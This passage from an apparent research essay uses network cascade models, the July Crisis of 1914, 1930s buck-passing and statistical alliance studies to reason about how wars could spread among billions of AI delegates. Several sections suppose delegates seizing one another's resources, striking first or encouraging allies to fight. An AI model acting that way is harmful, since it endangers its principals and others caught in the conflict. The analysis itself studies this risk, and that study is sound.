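Trade protects an AI delegate when others gain more from trading with it than from seizing its resources. Jackson and Nei noted that a country whose wealth lies mainly in its people's skills is a less attractive target, because a conqueror cannot easily take those skills. A delegate's computers might be much easier to take over and use. Very capable delegates might also need little from one another and so have less to lose by attacking.

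### How far a war spreads

Once fighting starts, its reach depends on how many others each new participant brings in. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that everyone who enters a war has *k* further allies who are not yet in it, and that each of these joins with probability *p*. Each entrant then brings in *R* = *kp* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the average number of participants, including whoever started the war, is

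1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

With ten further allies and an 8 per cent chance that each joins, *R* is 0.8 and the war involves five actors on average.

Even if *R* is above 1, the war may die out, because the first few participants may happen to bring in nobody. Suppose the number of agents each entrant brings in follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of independent events that occur when each is unlikely. The chance *q* that the war dies out then satisfies *q* = e^(*R*(*q* − 1)), because every chain of entrants has to die out separately.

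| *R* | Chance that the war dies out early | How far it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 5 actors on average |
| 0.95 | 100% | 20 actors on average |
| 1.2 | 69% | Otherwise about 31% of a large random network |
| 1.5 | 42% | Otherwise about 58% |
| 2 | 20% | Otherwise about 80% |

Few wars end at an intermediate size. When *R* is 1.5, the wars that die out involve fewer than three actors on average, while the rest would draw in more than four billion of the eight billion delegates. One of these larger wars would need about 50 rounds of joining to reach its first billion. If each round took a second, that would take about 50 seconds, leaving nobody time to negotiate.

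If delegates bind themselves in code to defend an ally in all circumstances, *p* is 1 and *R* equals *k*, so two further allies each are enough to make every war general. If they commit to defending only allies who did not strike first, an aggressor's allies stay out and the war spreads only through the victim's side.

### Allies that decide alike

The calculation assumes that allies decide independently. If each entrant's ten allies instead all make the same choice, with an 8 per cent chance that they all join and a 92 per cent chance that none does, *R* is still 0.8 and the average war still involves five actors. But 92 per cent of wars then don't spread, and those that do spread involve 51 actors on average. With independent allies, only 43 per cent of wars don't spread, and those that do spread involve eight actors on average.

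The same thing happens above the threshold. With ten allies who each join with probability 15 per cent, a war dies out about 37 per cent of the time if they decide independently and about 91 per cent of the time if they decide together. Shared decisions make large wars less frequent, but they also make a long run of quarrels that stay small less reassuring.

A low *R* does not prevent a general war if the whole population makes the same choice. Suppose all delegates run on one model, respond identically to any given quarrel, and choose to fight in one quarrel out of ten. Nine quarrels will stay between the original parties, and the tenth will draw in everyone connected to them by a chain of alliances. To the extent that copies of a model act alike, a low average rate of joining is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a general war.

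### Allies that wait for one another

Allies may also watch what others do before committing themselves. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled such decisions in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002) and mentioned joining a political coalition as one example. Each actor in the model has a threshold and acts once that fraction of its neighbours in the network has acted. With a threshold of 20 per cent, an actor with five neighbours or fewer follows the first one to act, an actor with ten waits for two, and an actor with a thousand waits for 200.

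More ties therefore make war less likely to spread in Watts's model, whereas in the *R* calculation each extra ally is another route into the war. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares Watts's model with the spread of disease. If actors have ten ties on average, a disease spreads widely when its chance of passing along each tie is above roughly one tenth, while a cascade in Watts's model spreads widely when the threshold is below one tenth.

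Watts found that very large cascades need a connected, network-wide group of actors who will each act if just one neighbour does. Such a group cannot form if ties are so few that the network is fragmented, or so many that most actors have too many inactive neighbours for one active neighbour to move them. When the number of ties is just below that upper limit, almost every disturbance fades away, but a rare one spreads to nearly the whole network and cannot be told apart beforehand from those that fade. A dense network of delegates could therefore absorb thousands of quarrels and still be vulnerable to a general war.

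Clustering means that an actor's allies are also allied with one another. It slows a war's spread when allies decide independently, because many of a new entrant's allies are already fighting. If half of ten allies are already fighting, *R* falls from 1.5 to 0.75. When allies wait for one another, clustering can speed up a cascade, because several members of a group can together push the next one over its threshold. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reports that large threshold cascades occur more easily on clustered networks. *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, which models how false stories spread, found that starting a cascade in a tight cluster could raise its chance of reaching most of the network from about 65 per cent to more than 85 per cent.

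A defensive coalition can grow in the same way. When there are billions of small delegates, each has good reason to wait while an attacker is still weak. But a tightly connected group could start resisting long before the attacker threatened everybody, if a few early volunteers were enough to bring in the rest.

### Friends on both sides

Some actors have allies on both sides of a war. Under balance theory, such an actor is in an unbalanced triangle, and can restore balance either by reconciling its two friends or by turning against one of them. If it mediates, the war does not spread through it. Let *m* be the fraction of allies that mediate instead of fighting. Then *R* = *kp*(1 − *m*), so if *R* would otherwise be 1.5, it falls below 1 once more than a third of allies mediate. If 40 per cent mediate, *R* is 0.9 and the war involves ten actors on average.

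The damage done by the first strike affects whether a common friend reconciles the two sides or joins one of them. In the three-actor version of Kułakowski's model, enemies make peace only if their hostility is weaker than both of their friendships with the third actor. A mediator might still succeed after a raid on a data store, but probably not after an attack that kills someone's principal. Mediators also need time, so they would be of little use if each round of allies joining the war took a second, unless the allies had agreed in advance to wait for them.

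Marvel and colleagues speculated that a divided community might reunite by turning its attention away from the division, building friendships across it, and only then returning to the original dispute. In Kułakowski's model, this works by raising average friendliness above zero. Trade between members of opposing blocs might have the same effect among delegates.

### Billions of actors with few ties

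The main results of balance theory concern networks in which everyone has a relationship with everyone else. That may describe the six great powers of 1907 reasonably well, but each of eight billion delegates would have a relationship with almost none of the others. If each had 100 contacts chosen at random, the chance that two of a delegate's contacts knew each other would be about one in 80 million. Only about one delegate in 16,000 would belong to any triangle of mutual contacts, so balance theory would apply to almost none of them.

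Real contacts are clustered, since neighbours and colleagues tend to know one another. Pressure towards balance would then act mainly inside small groups, and might split a street or a company without dividing the whole world into two blocs. Sparse ties also make quarrels easier to settle. *Universality class of triad dynamics on a triangular lattice* studied a grid in which each tie belongs to only two triangles. Changing a tie to balance one triangle can therefore unbalance at most one other, whereas in a complete network of eight billion members it could unbalance billions.

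Averages can be misleading when a few actors have far more ties than the rest. Suppose that 99 in every 100 delegates have ten allies each and the other has 1,000, perhaps because it runs a security service. The average is about 20, but half of all ties lead to one of the large delegates, so an actor reached by following a tie has about 500 further allies on average. If each ally has a 5 per cent chance of joining, the true *R* is therefore about 25, rather than the 1 or so that the average would give. In Watts's model, by contrast, the large delegates would be very hard to draw in, because each would wait for many of its allies to act first.

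The *R* calculation also assumes that chains of allies rarely loop back on themselves. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared calculations that make this assumption with simulations of Watts's model on real networks. The calculations correctly located the point at which large cascades begin for Facebook friendships and for the links between Internet networks, but not for the other networks tested.

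All these models give actors fixed rules, whereas delegates could work out where a rule was leading and change it. If they saw that a quarrel was close to becoming a general war, some might stay out or press their allies to stop. Others might conclude that the war was coming anyway and strike first, which would raise *p* when a lower *p* would help most.

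## Case studies of 1914 and the 1930s

On 7 July 1914, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, told his fellow ministers that attacking Serbia might bring Russia into the war, and they went ahead with the plan. Scholars still argue about whether the other great powers followed because they could not risk losing an ally. The usual example of buck-passing comes from the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would stop Hitler.

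If dependence on allies explains why the war of 1914 spread, the powers that most needed their partners should have joined first, set the fewest conditions, and been unable to restrain a reckless partner. Powers that could survive alone should have held back.

### What the powers had promised

The main alliances of 1914 were defensive, so none of them obliged a state to help an ally start a war.

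| Power | Promise before July 1914 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | To help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked it | Backed an attack on Serbia, then declared war on Russia and France |
| Russia | To help France against a German attack, with no treaty to defend Serbia | Mobilised in support of Serbia |
| France | To help Russia against a German attack | Backed Russia throughout |
| Britain | To uphold Belgian neutrality, with no promise to fight for France or Russia | Declared war when Germany invaded Belgium |
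| Italy | To help its allies if other great powers attacked them without provocation | Stayed neutral |

In 1914, Germany promised more than its treaty required, Russia acted for a country with which it had no treaty, and Italy stayed out, arguing that its allies were the attackers. Legal obligation therefore explains little of what these states did. Their behavior is still consistent with chain-ganging, because a state that depends on an ally has a reason to fight for it with or without a treaty.

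### Restraint in the Balkan crises

In autumn 1912, Serbia and its Balkan allies defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Serbia demanded a corridor to the Adriatic Sea. Austria-Hungary refused to allow it and mobilised part of its army. On 28 November, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told the leaders of the South German states that Germany would have to support Austria-Hungary in a war, whatever had caused it. According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), he said that Germany would otherwise have "to fight alone at a later stage with a weakened Austria beside us".

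Chain-ganging theory attributes this reasoning to a dependent ally, and implies that Germany could not have held Austria-Hungary back. Yet Germany withdrew its support on 11 December, and Cambridge Blog reports that this dissuaded Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia. Germany needed its ally as much as it had two weeks earlier, but a war was now likely to do Germany more harm, because a British minister had warned the German ambassador early in December that Britain would not let Germany crush France.

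Allies did not always urge caution. In the summer of 1913, Italy refused to accept that its alliance with Austria-Hungary covered an Austro-Hungarian war against Serbia, and Austria-Hungary did not attack. But that October, with German encouragement, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum to withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia complied.

France, meanwhile, was urging Russia to act more forcefully. France had given Russia little support in a dispute over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia had given France little in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. After that, as Christensen and Snyder recount, French leaders worried more about Russia abandoning them than about Russia dragging them into a Balkan war. Some officials thought a war over the Balkans would be the best kind, because Russia would be certain to take part. In November 1912, France's war minister complained to a Russian officer that Russia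 was responding too weakly to Austria-Hungary. Russia held back because a review had found its military stocks too low for a war, and because it believed Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary.

The French depended on their ally, and this made them eager to join its quarrel. Waltz's picture of a state following its partner over a cliff does not fit this well. An AI delegate that feared having to fight alone later might likewise encourage its allies to start a fight now, while they had their own reasons to keep fighting.

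### Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany's ambassador in Vienna at first advised against hasty action. *July Crisis 1914* (Mombauer, 2018) recounts that when Kaiser Wilhelm II read about this, he wrote in the margin that it was "very stupid" and none of the ambassador's business. The ambassador stopped urging caution. The Kaiser thus ended an attempt to restrain Austria-Hungary, whereas if Germany had been dragged along unwillingly by its ally, we would expect its leaders to have tried restraint and failed.

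On 5 July 1914, an Austro-Hungarian envoy brought Berlin a letter asking for support. Austria-Hungary's ambassador, Szögyény-Marich (1914), reported the Kaiser's answer in a telegram since published as *The "Blank Check"*. Germany would fully support Austria-Hungary, even if Austria-Hungary and Russia went to war. The Kaiser thought Russia was not ready to fight, and he would regret it if Austria-Hungary missed such a favourable moment. The next day, Bethmann Hollweg (1914) confirmed the promise in a telegram published as *Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary*. He wrote that the Kaiser could not interfere in the quarrel with Serbia but would stand by his ally, as he said the alliance required. The treaty did not require Germany to support an attack on Serbia.

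German leaders had several reasons for the promise, and historians disagree about which mattered most. *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015) describes a gamble on a quick local victory. German leaders assumed that Austria-Hungary would attack at once, that Russia was unready, and that the Tsar would not defend a country accused of sheltering the killers of a royal heir. On 5 July, Bethmann Hollweg did not think a European war was probable, but if one had to come, he preferred 1914 to a later year, when Russia would be stronger. He hoped that if Russia backed down, the crisis would split the Entente of Russia, France and Britain.

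German officials also welcomed a Balkan crisis because they depended on Austria-Hungary, which had not been involved in the Moroccan crises but would certainly take part in any war that followed a crisis in the Balkans. French officials had reasoned the same way about Russia in 1912.

A promise that looks reckless from outside can still be a reasonable choice for the state that makes it. It is odd for a great power to let a weaker one decide whether both will fight, as Germany did with Austria-Hungary in 1914. In *After Sarajevo*, Zagare modelled Germany's decision as a game in which the players lack full information about one another. He found that the promise was consistent both with an equilibrium of the game and with what German and Austro-Hungarian leaders believed at the time.

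The promise strengthened those in Vienna who already wanted war. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) concludes that the promise made a diplomatic solution the least favoured option there. On 7 July, all the ministers except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, agreed to make demands of Serbia that it would almost certainly refuse. They thought that even a humiliating diplomatic defeat for Serbia would be worthless.

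But Austria-Hungary did not attack at once, as Germany had assumed it would. Many soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and the French president was due to visit Russia from 21 to 23 July. Austria-Hungary waited until he was leaving to deliver its ultimatum, so that France and Russia could not plan their response face to face. In early July, Germany had promised to support a quick strike, and Austria-Hungary used that promise for an attack at the end of the month. Germany could have set an expiry date on its promise or asked to approve the ultimatum. AI delegates could write such limits into a pact, provided they thought of them before the crisis.

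### How a local war became a general one

On 23 July, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands. Serbia accepted almost all of them, and even the Kaiser thought there was no longer any reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war anyway on 28 July.

Russia's support for Serbia is hard to explain by dependence, because Serbia was too small for its defeat to leave Russia exposed to conquest. On 24 July 1914, Russian ministers agreed to advise the Serbs not to resist an invasion, but they also sought permission to mobilise. Preparations began two days later, and general mobilisation followed on 30 July. Russia saw itself as a protector of Slavic peoples, and Mombauer thinks each power feared losing its standing if it looked weak to its allies or its own people. These motives fit entanglement better than chain-ganging.

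French backing made it easier for Russia to stand firm. During the presidential visit, the two governments had agreed to oppose any Austro-Hungarian measure against Serbia, apparently without discussing what redress Austria-Hungary might fairly demand for the murder. France's leaders wanted to reassure Russia that they would fight, but they also wanted to convince Britain that they had not sought the war, so they delayed mobilisation and kept their troops ten kilometres behind the border.

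Germany's war plan did much to spread the fighting. The historian Matthew Stibbe explains that the Schlieffen Plan meant a war with Russia would very likely begin with an attack on France, and that its route through Belgium ensured Britain would enter too. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had favoured a limited attack on Russia while German troops held defences in the west, which might have kept a war in eastern Europe. Schlieffen rejected that plan because he thought France could easily break through those defences.

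According to Christensen and Snyder, his plan also made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary, because it left few German troops to face Russia in the first weeks. Germany's own planners therefore created part of the dependence that pulled it into its ally's quarrel. AI delegates could make the same mistake if they planned to disable an enemy's strongest ally before turning to the enemy itself. Every small dispute would then begin with an attack on an agent that was not yet involved.

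German planners were also acting before Russia ordered general mobilisation. *The First World War*, a history of the last years of the Habsburg monarchy, reports that on 26 July the younger Moltke, by then chief of staff, drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops through. Germany rejected a British proposal for mediation the same day. The book also reports that on 29 July Moltke told the chancellor that French involvement would be inevitable if Germany and Austria-Hungary mobilised.

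Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Austria-Hungary only when it became clear that Britain would fight. By then Austria-Hungary had started its war or was about to, and German generals were telling their counterparts in Vienna to hurry. The attempt failed even though Germany had influence over Austria-Hungary, because its leaders used that influence late and in opposite directions.

The best evidence for chain-ganging comes from after the war began. Because Germany attacked France first, Russia could have waited for the two to exhaust each other, and some Russians had recommended this. In 1910 a Russian officer told a French colleague that Russia should not attack until its mobilisation was complete, about two weeks after France's. But from about 1911, Russian planners increasingly feared that France would collapse quickly and leave Germany free to turn east.

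In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before it had fully mobilised its army, or even the attacking units' supply trains. Germany moved two army corps from the west, which may have helped France a little. The Germans then encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Christensen and Snyder cite Soviet archival research to reject the common view that Russia attacked in return for French railway loans. Russia took a great risk to save France, for the reason their theory gives.

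Britain, protected by the sea and its navy, was the least dependent on its allies and made the most limited commitment, as the theory predicts. Its cabinet was divided until Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain planned to send only about four divisions at first. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, faced Snyder's alliance dilemma. He feared that a firm promise would make France and Russia readier to risk war, but his silence let German leaders hope that Britain would stay neutral. The events of December 1912 suggest that an early warning could have helped, though Grey could hardly have given one in July 1914 without his cabinet's support.

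### Allies who wanted the war

The decisions in Vienna and Berlin support Tierney's view that chain-ganging did not start the war of 1914. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded mobilisation against Serbia the day after the assassination. Germany had held Austria-Hungary back nineteen months earlier, but this time told it not to delay. Mombauer judges that most leaders in the two capitals did not want a European war but were willing to risk one.

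Historians have explained that willingness in different ways. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility and that its aggressive policy arose from instability at home. Marc Trachtenberg has since criticised this thesis, and Christopher Clark has argued that all the powers shared responsibility. Disinterested scholars still cannot agree more than a century later, according to an H-Diplo review. Many accounts also emphasise preventive motives. German generals believed they could defeat Russia in 1914 but not after it had enlarged its army and improved its railways.

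These explanations are partly compatible with chain-ganging. In his 1912 remark, Bethmann Hollweg feared having to fight later beside a weaker ally, a concern about both dependence and decline. A government that needs its ally and expects it to weaken has a reason to fight early. Dependence can therefore make a cautious state hawkish, which blurs Tierney's distinction between states dragged into war and states that welcome it.

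Christensen and Snyder's *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* defends the narrower claim about how the war spread. Russia's rush into East Prussia fits that claim, but Germany's behaviour in early July does not, because Berlin helped cause the war it supposedly could not avoid.

Recent work on restraint suggests that the alliances themselves were less dangerous than they had seemed. Mombauer cites Mulligan's 2010 judgement that before the war they "generally functioned as a restraint on war". Pressman argued in *Warring Friends* (2008) that a powerful state can restrain an ally if it is prepared to use its power, and that divided leaders make this harder. Germany met these conditions in December 1912 but not in July 1914. Weaker partners, such as South Korea in the 2026 study by Peh, Park and Paik, have fewer ways to restrain an ally.

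Restraint also takes time. Germany's chancellor had five days between the ultimatum and the declaration of war and still acted too late, whereas AI delegates might have only seconds.

### The Rhineland and Czechoslovakia

The peace settlement after the First World War barred German troops from the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France and Belgium. Hitler sent them back in on 7 March 1936. France had the most to lose and had a large army nearby, but its foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister that this was an occasion for Britain to take the lead. Neither country used force. A buck-passing account predicts this, but the Rhineland is a weak test because Hitler had occupied German territory, so there was no victim to defend. Many people in Britain did not think the move was worth a war.

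Czechoslovakia is a better test. In 1938 Hitler demanded its German-speaking border regions, and France was bound by treaty to defend it. Czechoslovakia had 34 good divisions and strong fortifications, so Germany would have needed most of its army to conquer it. By Christensen and Snyder's figures, this would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west. But in September, France and Britain agreed at Munich to let Germany take the border regions. A year later, France went to war for Poland in much worse conditions.

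Christensen and Snyder attribute this reversal to the change in British policy. French leaders thought France would lose a long war if it fought Germany alone but could win a defensive one with Britain fully mobilised. Britain offered no help in 1938. In 1939 it guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army, so France could expect British troops to arrive about six months after a war began.

France left the routes through Belgium open to draw Britain into a joint defence. It could have extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, to the English Channel, but French leaders feared that Britain would then rely on the line and send no troops. The British war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, suggested announcing that no British army would ever come, so that France would finish the line at its own expense. When allies each try to shift the burden of defence to the other, both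 can end up less safe than if either had accepted it.

The Soviet Union had promised to help Czechoslovakia only if France did, and France would not fight without Britain, so each government could keep its word while doing nothing. Conditional promises protect a state from fighting alone, but they produce a coalition only if somebody commits first. AI delegates could easily build longer chains of such promises. They would need a rule for putting them into effect, such as one that commits everybody simultaneously once enough have agreed.

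### The failed talks with the Soviet Union

In March 1939, Hitler occupied Prague, and Britain and France promised to defend Poland. They then spent months negotiating with the Soviet Union. Their military delegation travelled to Russia by slow passenger ship and reached Moscow only on 11 August. The Soviet negotiators asked whether their troops could cross Poland to fight Germany. Poland refused, fearing that the troops would not leave. On 23 August, the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, with a secret protocol that divided much of eastern Europe between the two countries.

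Christensen and Snyder see Stalin as the clearest buck-passer of the period. As early as 1925, he said that if war came, the Soviet Union should act last so that it could decide the outcome. In 1939 he thought France and Britain were strong enough to hold Germany alone. A general back from the Spanish Civil War had persuaded him that massed tanks could not win quick victories. The Anglo-French guarantee of Poland made waiting even more attractive, because it made France a likely next target for Germany. Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" when France collapsed in 1940.

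However, Stalin gained more than time from the pact. Hitler offered him eastern Poland and a free hand in several neighbouring countries, which Britain and France could not match. This looks much like what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. Stalin may have been both bandwagoning and passing the buck, and his conduct in August 1939 does not show which motive was stronger.

### Buying time to rearm

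The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that British leaders gave way to Germany to postpone a war they thought was coming. In their account, Britain recognised the German threat early, and by 1936 its leaders believed the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour. They wanted to delay the war because they expected rearmament to restore the balance by the end of the decade.

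Britain's military spending can help distinguish buying time from buck-passing. A government that is buying time should build the forces it will need, while a buck-passer should leave the most expensive ones to an ally. Britain did some of each, spending heavily on air defence but keeping its army small until 1939. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, complained in early 1938 that British policy assumed France could defend two or perhaps three frontiers without a British expeditionary force. The air programme supports Ripsman and Levy's view that Britain was buying time, while the neglect of the army supports Christensen and Snyder's buck-passing explanation.

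On land, the delay helped Germany. Christensen and Snyder give these figures:

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35 |
| Bunkers in Germany's western fortifications | 517 | 11,283 |
| Czechoslovak divisions able to resist Germany | 34 | 0 |

Only seven of the 35 German divisions were first-line units, but the French had still lost most of their advantage. Germany had also taken over Czechoslovakia's arms industry. These figures show that waiting helped Germany, but not that British leaders knew it would, and not all of them were sure that war was coming. After Munich, the Foreign Office official Alexander Cadogan considered the warning that Germany would eventually attack Britain and remarked that "many things may happen before that". He seems to have been waiting to learn more about Hitler rather than working to a timetable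 for war.

An AI delegate, too, would gain from buying time only if its defences improved faster than the attacker's strength.

### How much two wars can prove

Christensen and Snyder compared only two wars, but they got some extra evidence by examining governments individually. Britain's caution in 1914 and Russia's change of plan after 1910 both fit their theory. Their most useful comparison is between Russia at the end of 1913 and the Soviet Union at the end of 1939. Both would probably have to fight Germany eventually, could expect it to attack France first, and would be stronger in two or three years. Yet Russia rushed to help France, while Stalin waited. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to Stalin's greater faith in defence. But Stalin had also killed or imprisoned many of his senior officers, and his forces had fought a border war with Japan in the summer of 1939.

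The two cases are not independent either. Leaders in the 1930s remembered 1914, and some may have avoided firm alliances because they blamed such alliances for the earlier war. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence for this explanation, but acknowledged that it had not been a major focus of their research. If the explanation is right, fear of chain-ganging helped cause the buck-passing, and beliefs about attack and defence mattered less.

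Policy could also shape those beliefs, as it shaped Gamelin's changing estimates of German defences. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart decided that Britain should not send a large army to the continent, and only later developed his ideas about why defence would prevail against tanks. Christensen and Snyder responded to such doubts by arguing that leaders still had to make strategic calculations, if only to make their policies look plausible.

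Later research has changed the 1914 case more than the 1930s one. In 1990, Christensen and Snyder attributed the First World War largely to a spiral in which alliances magnified local disputes. Mombauer gives much more weight to deliberate choices in Vienna and Berlin, made before the other powers knew what was planned. If she is right, even a perfect theory of how allies behave once a crisis is under way would not explain the decisions that made this one so dangerous.

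Scholars chose both cases because they ended in world wars. In 1912, many of the governments that went to war in 1914 had the same alliances and similar war plans, but they kept a Balkan war from spreading. Estimating how often allies enlarge or contain a conflict requires also counting the crises that did not lead to a wider war.

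## Statistical studies of polarity, alliances and war

Statistical researchers try to count disputes that ended without war and alliances that nobody challenged, as well as the world wars. Most of them rely on the Correlates of War project, which lists wars, lesser disputes and alliances among states since 1816. J. David Singer, co-author of the 1964 argument for multipolarity, founded the project in the 1960s. A newer dataset, Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, records what states promised in each treaty.

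### Concentrated power and tight blocs

In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested whether war depends on how evenly the major powers share their strength. They measured how unequally population, industry and military resources were spread among those powers at five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965. They compared this with the amount of war that followed, counted in nation-months, so three states fighting for ten months count as 30. When a few states held most of the strength, more war tended to follow in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth.

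Wayman used much of the same data to test his distinction between power bipolarity, in which two states dominate, and alliance bipolarity, in which states form two blocs. He measured both for the four to eight major powers between 1815 and 1965. He treated power as bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. For alliances, he counted each bloc of mutually allied powers as one pole and each unallied power as its own pole, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. Six powers in two blocs of three would score 0.33, and six powers without alliances would score 1.

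The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars began in those years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wars differed much more in size. Three-quarters of those that began under power multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under power bipolarity were small. This contrast weakened somewhat when Wayman moved the boundaries between his categories.

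Alliances had a less consistent effect. In the twentieth century, the amount of war usually fell when blocs loosened from one measurement to the next (a correlation of −0.56, or about 31 per cent of the variation). In the nineteenth century, blocs tended to loosen before wars. Wayman suggested, but could not test, that rising hostility both made war more likely and led governments to leave their blocs to have more choice of allies.

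These results partly reconcile Waltz with Deutsch and Singer. Both sides could be right, because Waltz's case for two self-sufficient superpowers is about power and Deutsch and Singer's case for cross-cutting ties is about blocs. Wayman concluded that the safest arrangement for the nuclear age might be two dominant powers with loose alliances around them. His evidence for two dominant powers is more consistent than his evidence for loose alliances, since it holds in both centuries, but it concerns the size of wars and not their number.

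Michael Haas had reached a different conclusion in *International Subsystems*, that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". He compared regional systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, using lists of wars by Lewis Fry Richardson and Quincy Wright, and measured each system on dozens of variables. The Hawaiian cases make his sample unusual, because most later studies cover only recognised states, while Haas also counted groups that fought independently without being states.

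In one of Haas's analyses, the number of poles, the number of members and the frequency of war all rose together, so it is hard to tell whether extra poles cause wars or larger systems simply contain more members that can start one. Wayman objected that Haas had sorted whole historical systems into bipolar and multipolar without saying whether he defined poles by power or by alliances.

The choice of which actors to count can reverse a result. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita included all states, not just the major powers, and found that a larger number of poles was associated with more war in the twentieth century. His method counted a grouping of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 as one pole, the same as NATO. Adding it to the ten other groupings raised the number of possible pairs of poles from 45 to 55. Wayman compared eight published measures of alliance polarity with his own and found that some were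 negatively correlated with others. Anyone counting coalitions among eight billion delegates would have to decide whether a pact between two neighbours was a pole.

### How few systems there are

Wayman's 150 years of data contain about 31 readings, but each resembles the one before it. Successive readings of his alliance measure had a correlation of 0.52. By a standard formula, 31 readings with that correlation estimate an average about as precisely as ten independent ones.

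Real changes in polarity are even fewer. Most scholars recognise two, one from several great powers to two in 1945, when nuclear weapons also arrived, and one from two great powers to one in 1991. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the period before 1945. Wayman's rule classifies power as bipolar for about two-thirds of the years since 1815, whereas Waltz called the whole period before 1945 multipolar.

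These studies can show whether a theory fits the great powers of the past two centuries. No system in Wayman's sample had more than eight members, so applying his results to billions of delegates extrapolates far beyond his data. His results are more relevant to a world in which a few AI suppliers or blocs control nearly all the power.

### Whether pacts prevent attacks

Research on deterrence has far more cases than research on whole systems, because it compares pairs of states year by year. The outcome studied is usually a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes do not become wars.

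The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds showed in 2003 why the terms of an alliance matter. Using data from 1816 to 1944, she studied whether those terms made a potential attacker more or less likely to start a dispute.

| Promise | Effect on the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Outsiders will defend the potential target | Lower |
| Outsiders will join the potential attacker in an offensive | Higher |
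| Outsiders will stay neutral if the potential attacker fights | Higher |

A promise of neutrality lets an attacker expect that its victim will have less help. Germany obtained such a promise from the Soviet Union in August 1939, a week before invading Poland. Delegates could therefore make attacks more likely by announcing too clearly that they want to avoid other people's wars. Defensive pacts can also increase violent conflict if their wording allows members to strike first in anticipation of an attack.

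Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, challenged the claim that defence pacts prevent conflict. They followed states through ten-year periods, some of which included the signing of an alliance in year five, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after that point. Chicago Policy Review's summary of their findings, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), reports that new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars between 1816 and 1945, but with fewer disputes and no fewer wars after 1945. Kenwick and colleagues read the pre-1945 pattern as support for the "steps to war" theory, in which an alliance alarms a rival and the rival's response makes war more likely.

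Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that the deterrent effect survives many of their critics' changes. They thought the one change that altered the result might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory, but not a test of deterrence. They also saw no necessary contradiction between the two theories. For instance, a new pact could alarm a rival at first and deter it once the rival has adjusted.

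AI delegates might form and dissolve coalitions within hours. If new pacts are more dangerous than old ones, delegates that keep making new pacts would get much of the provocation and little of the deterrence from their alliances.

In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow tried to identify when each effect occurs. He used a formal model to show that both sides of the debate had included cases that could not settle the question, then re-analysed their data. He found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. Most of the eight billion delegates would be strangers to one another, and by Morrow's result, a pact aimed at a stranger would be more likely to provoke than one aimed at a known enemy.

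Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2025 that alliances in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries tended on the whole to deter war. *Alliances and War*, a textbook chapter that takes account of Choi's article, still calls the debate unsettled. It includes a simple test on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, which finds that states with defensive allies were neither significantly less likely to be attacked nor significantly more likely to start confrontations.

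The chapter attributes this result to its crude measure, which counts a state as protected if it has any defensive ally outside the pair, even one irrelevant to the dispute. Johnson and Leeds used a narrower measure in a 2011 study that found strong evidence of deterrence. They excluded pacts that did not apply to the challenger in question. They also excluded secret pacts, because a challenger cannot be deterred by a promise it does not know about. A secret pact between delegates would likewise fail to deter challengers, but it would still commit the delegates to fight.

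Who the allies are may also matter. *Do birds of a feather deter better?* (2025) reports that between 1816 and 2011, states whose defensive allies were culturally similar to one another were less often the targets of disputes or wars. It argues that such allies share interests and settle their own quarrels more easily, so outsiders believe their promises. Delegates running on the same model might also find each other's promises easier to believe, but their principals could still want very different things.

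### Pacts form where trouble is expected

States look for allies when they expect an attack, so simply comparing states with and without allies can make a useful pact look harmful. In a hypothetical example, 100 states are in danger, 900 are safe, and a pact halves the risk of attack for any state that has one.

| | States in danger | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| States with a pact | 80 of 100 | 100 of 900 |
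| Chance of attack without a pact | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of attack with a pact | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected attacks on states with a pact | 8 | 0.5 |
| Expected attacks on states without one | 4 | 8 |

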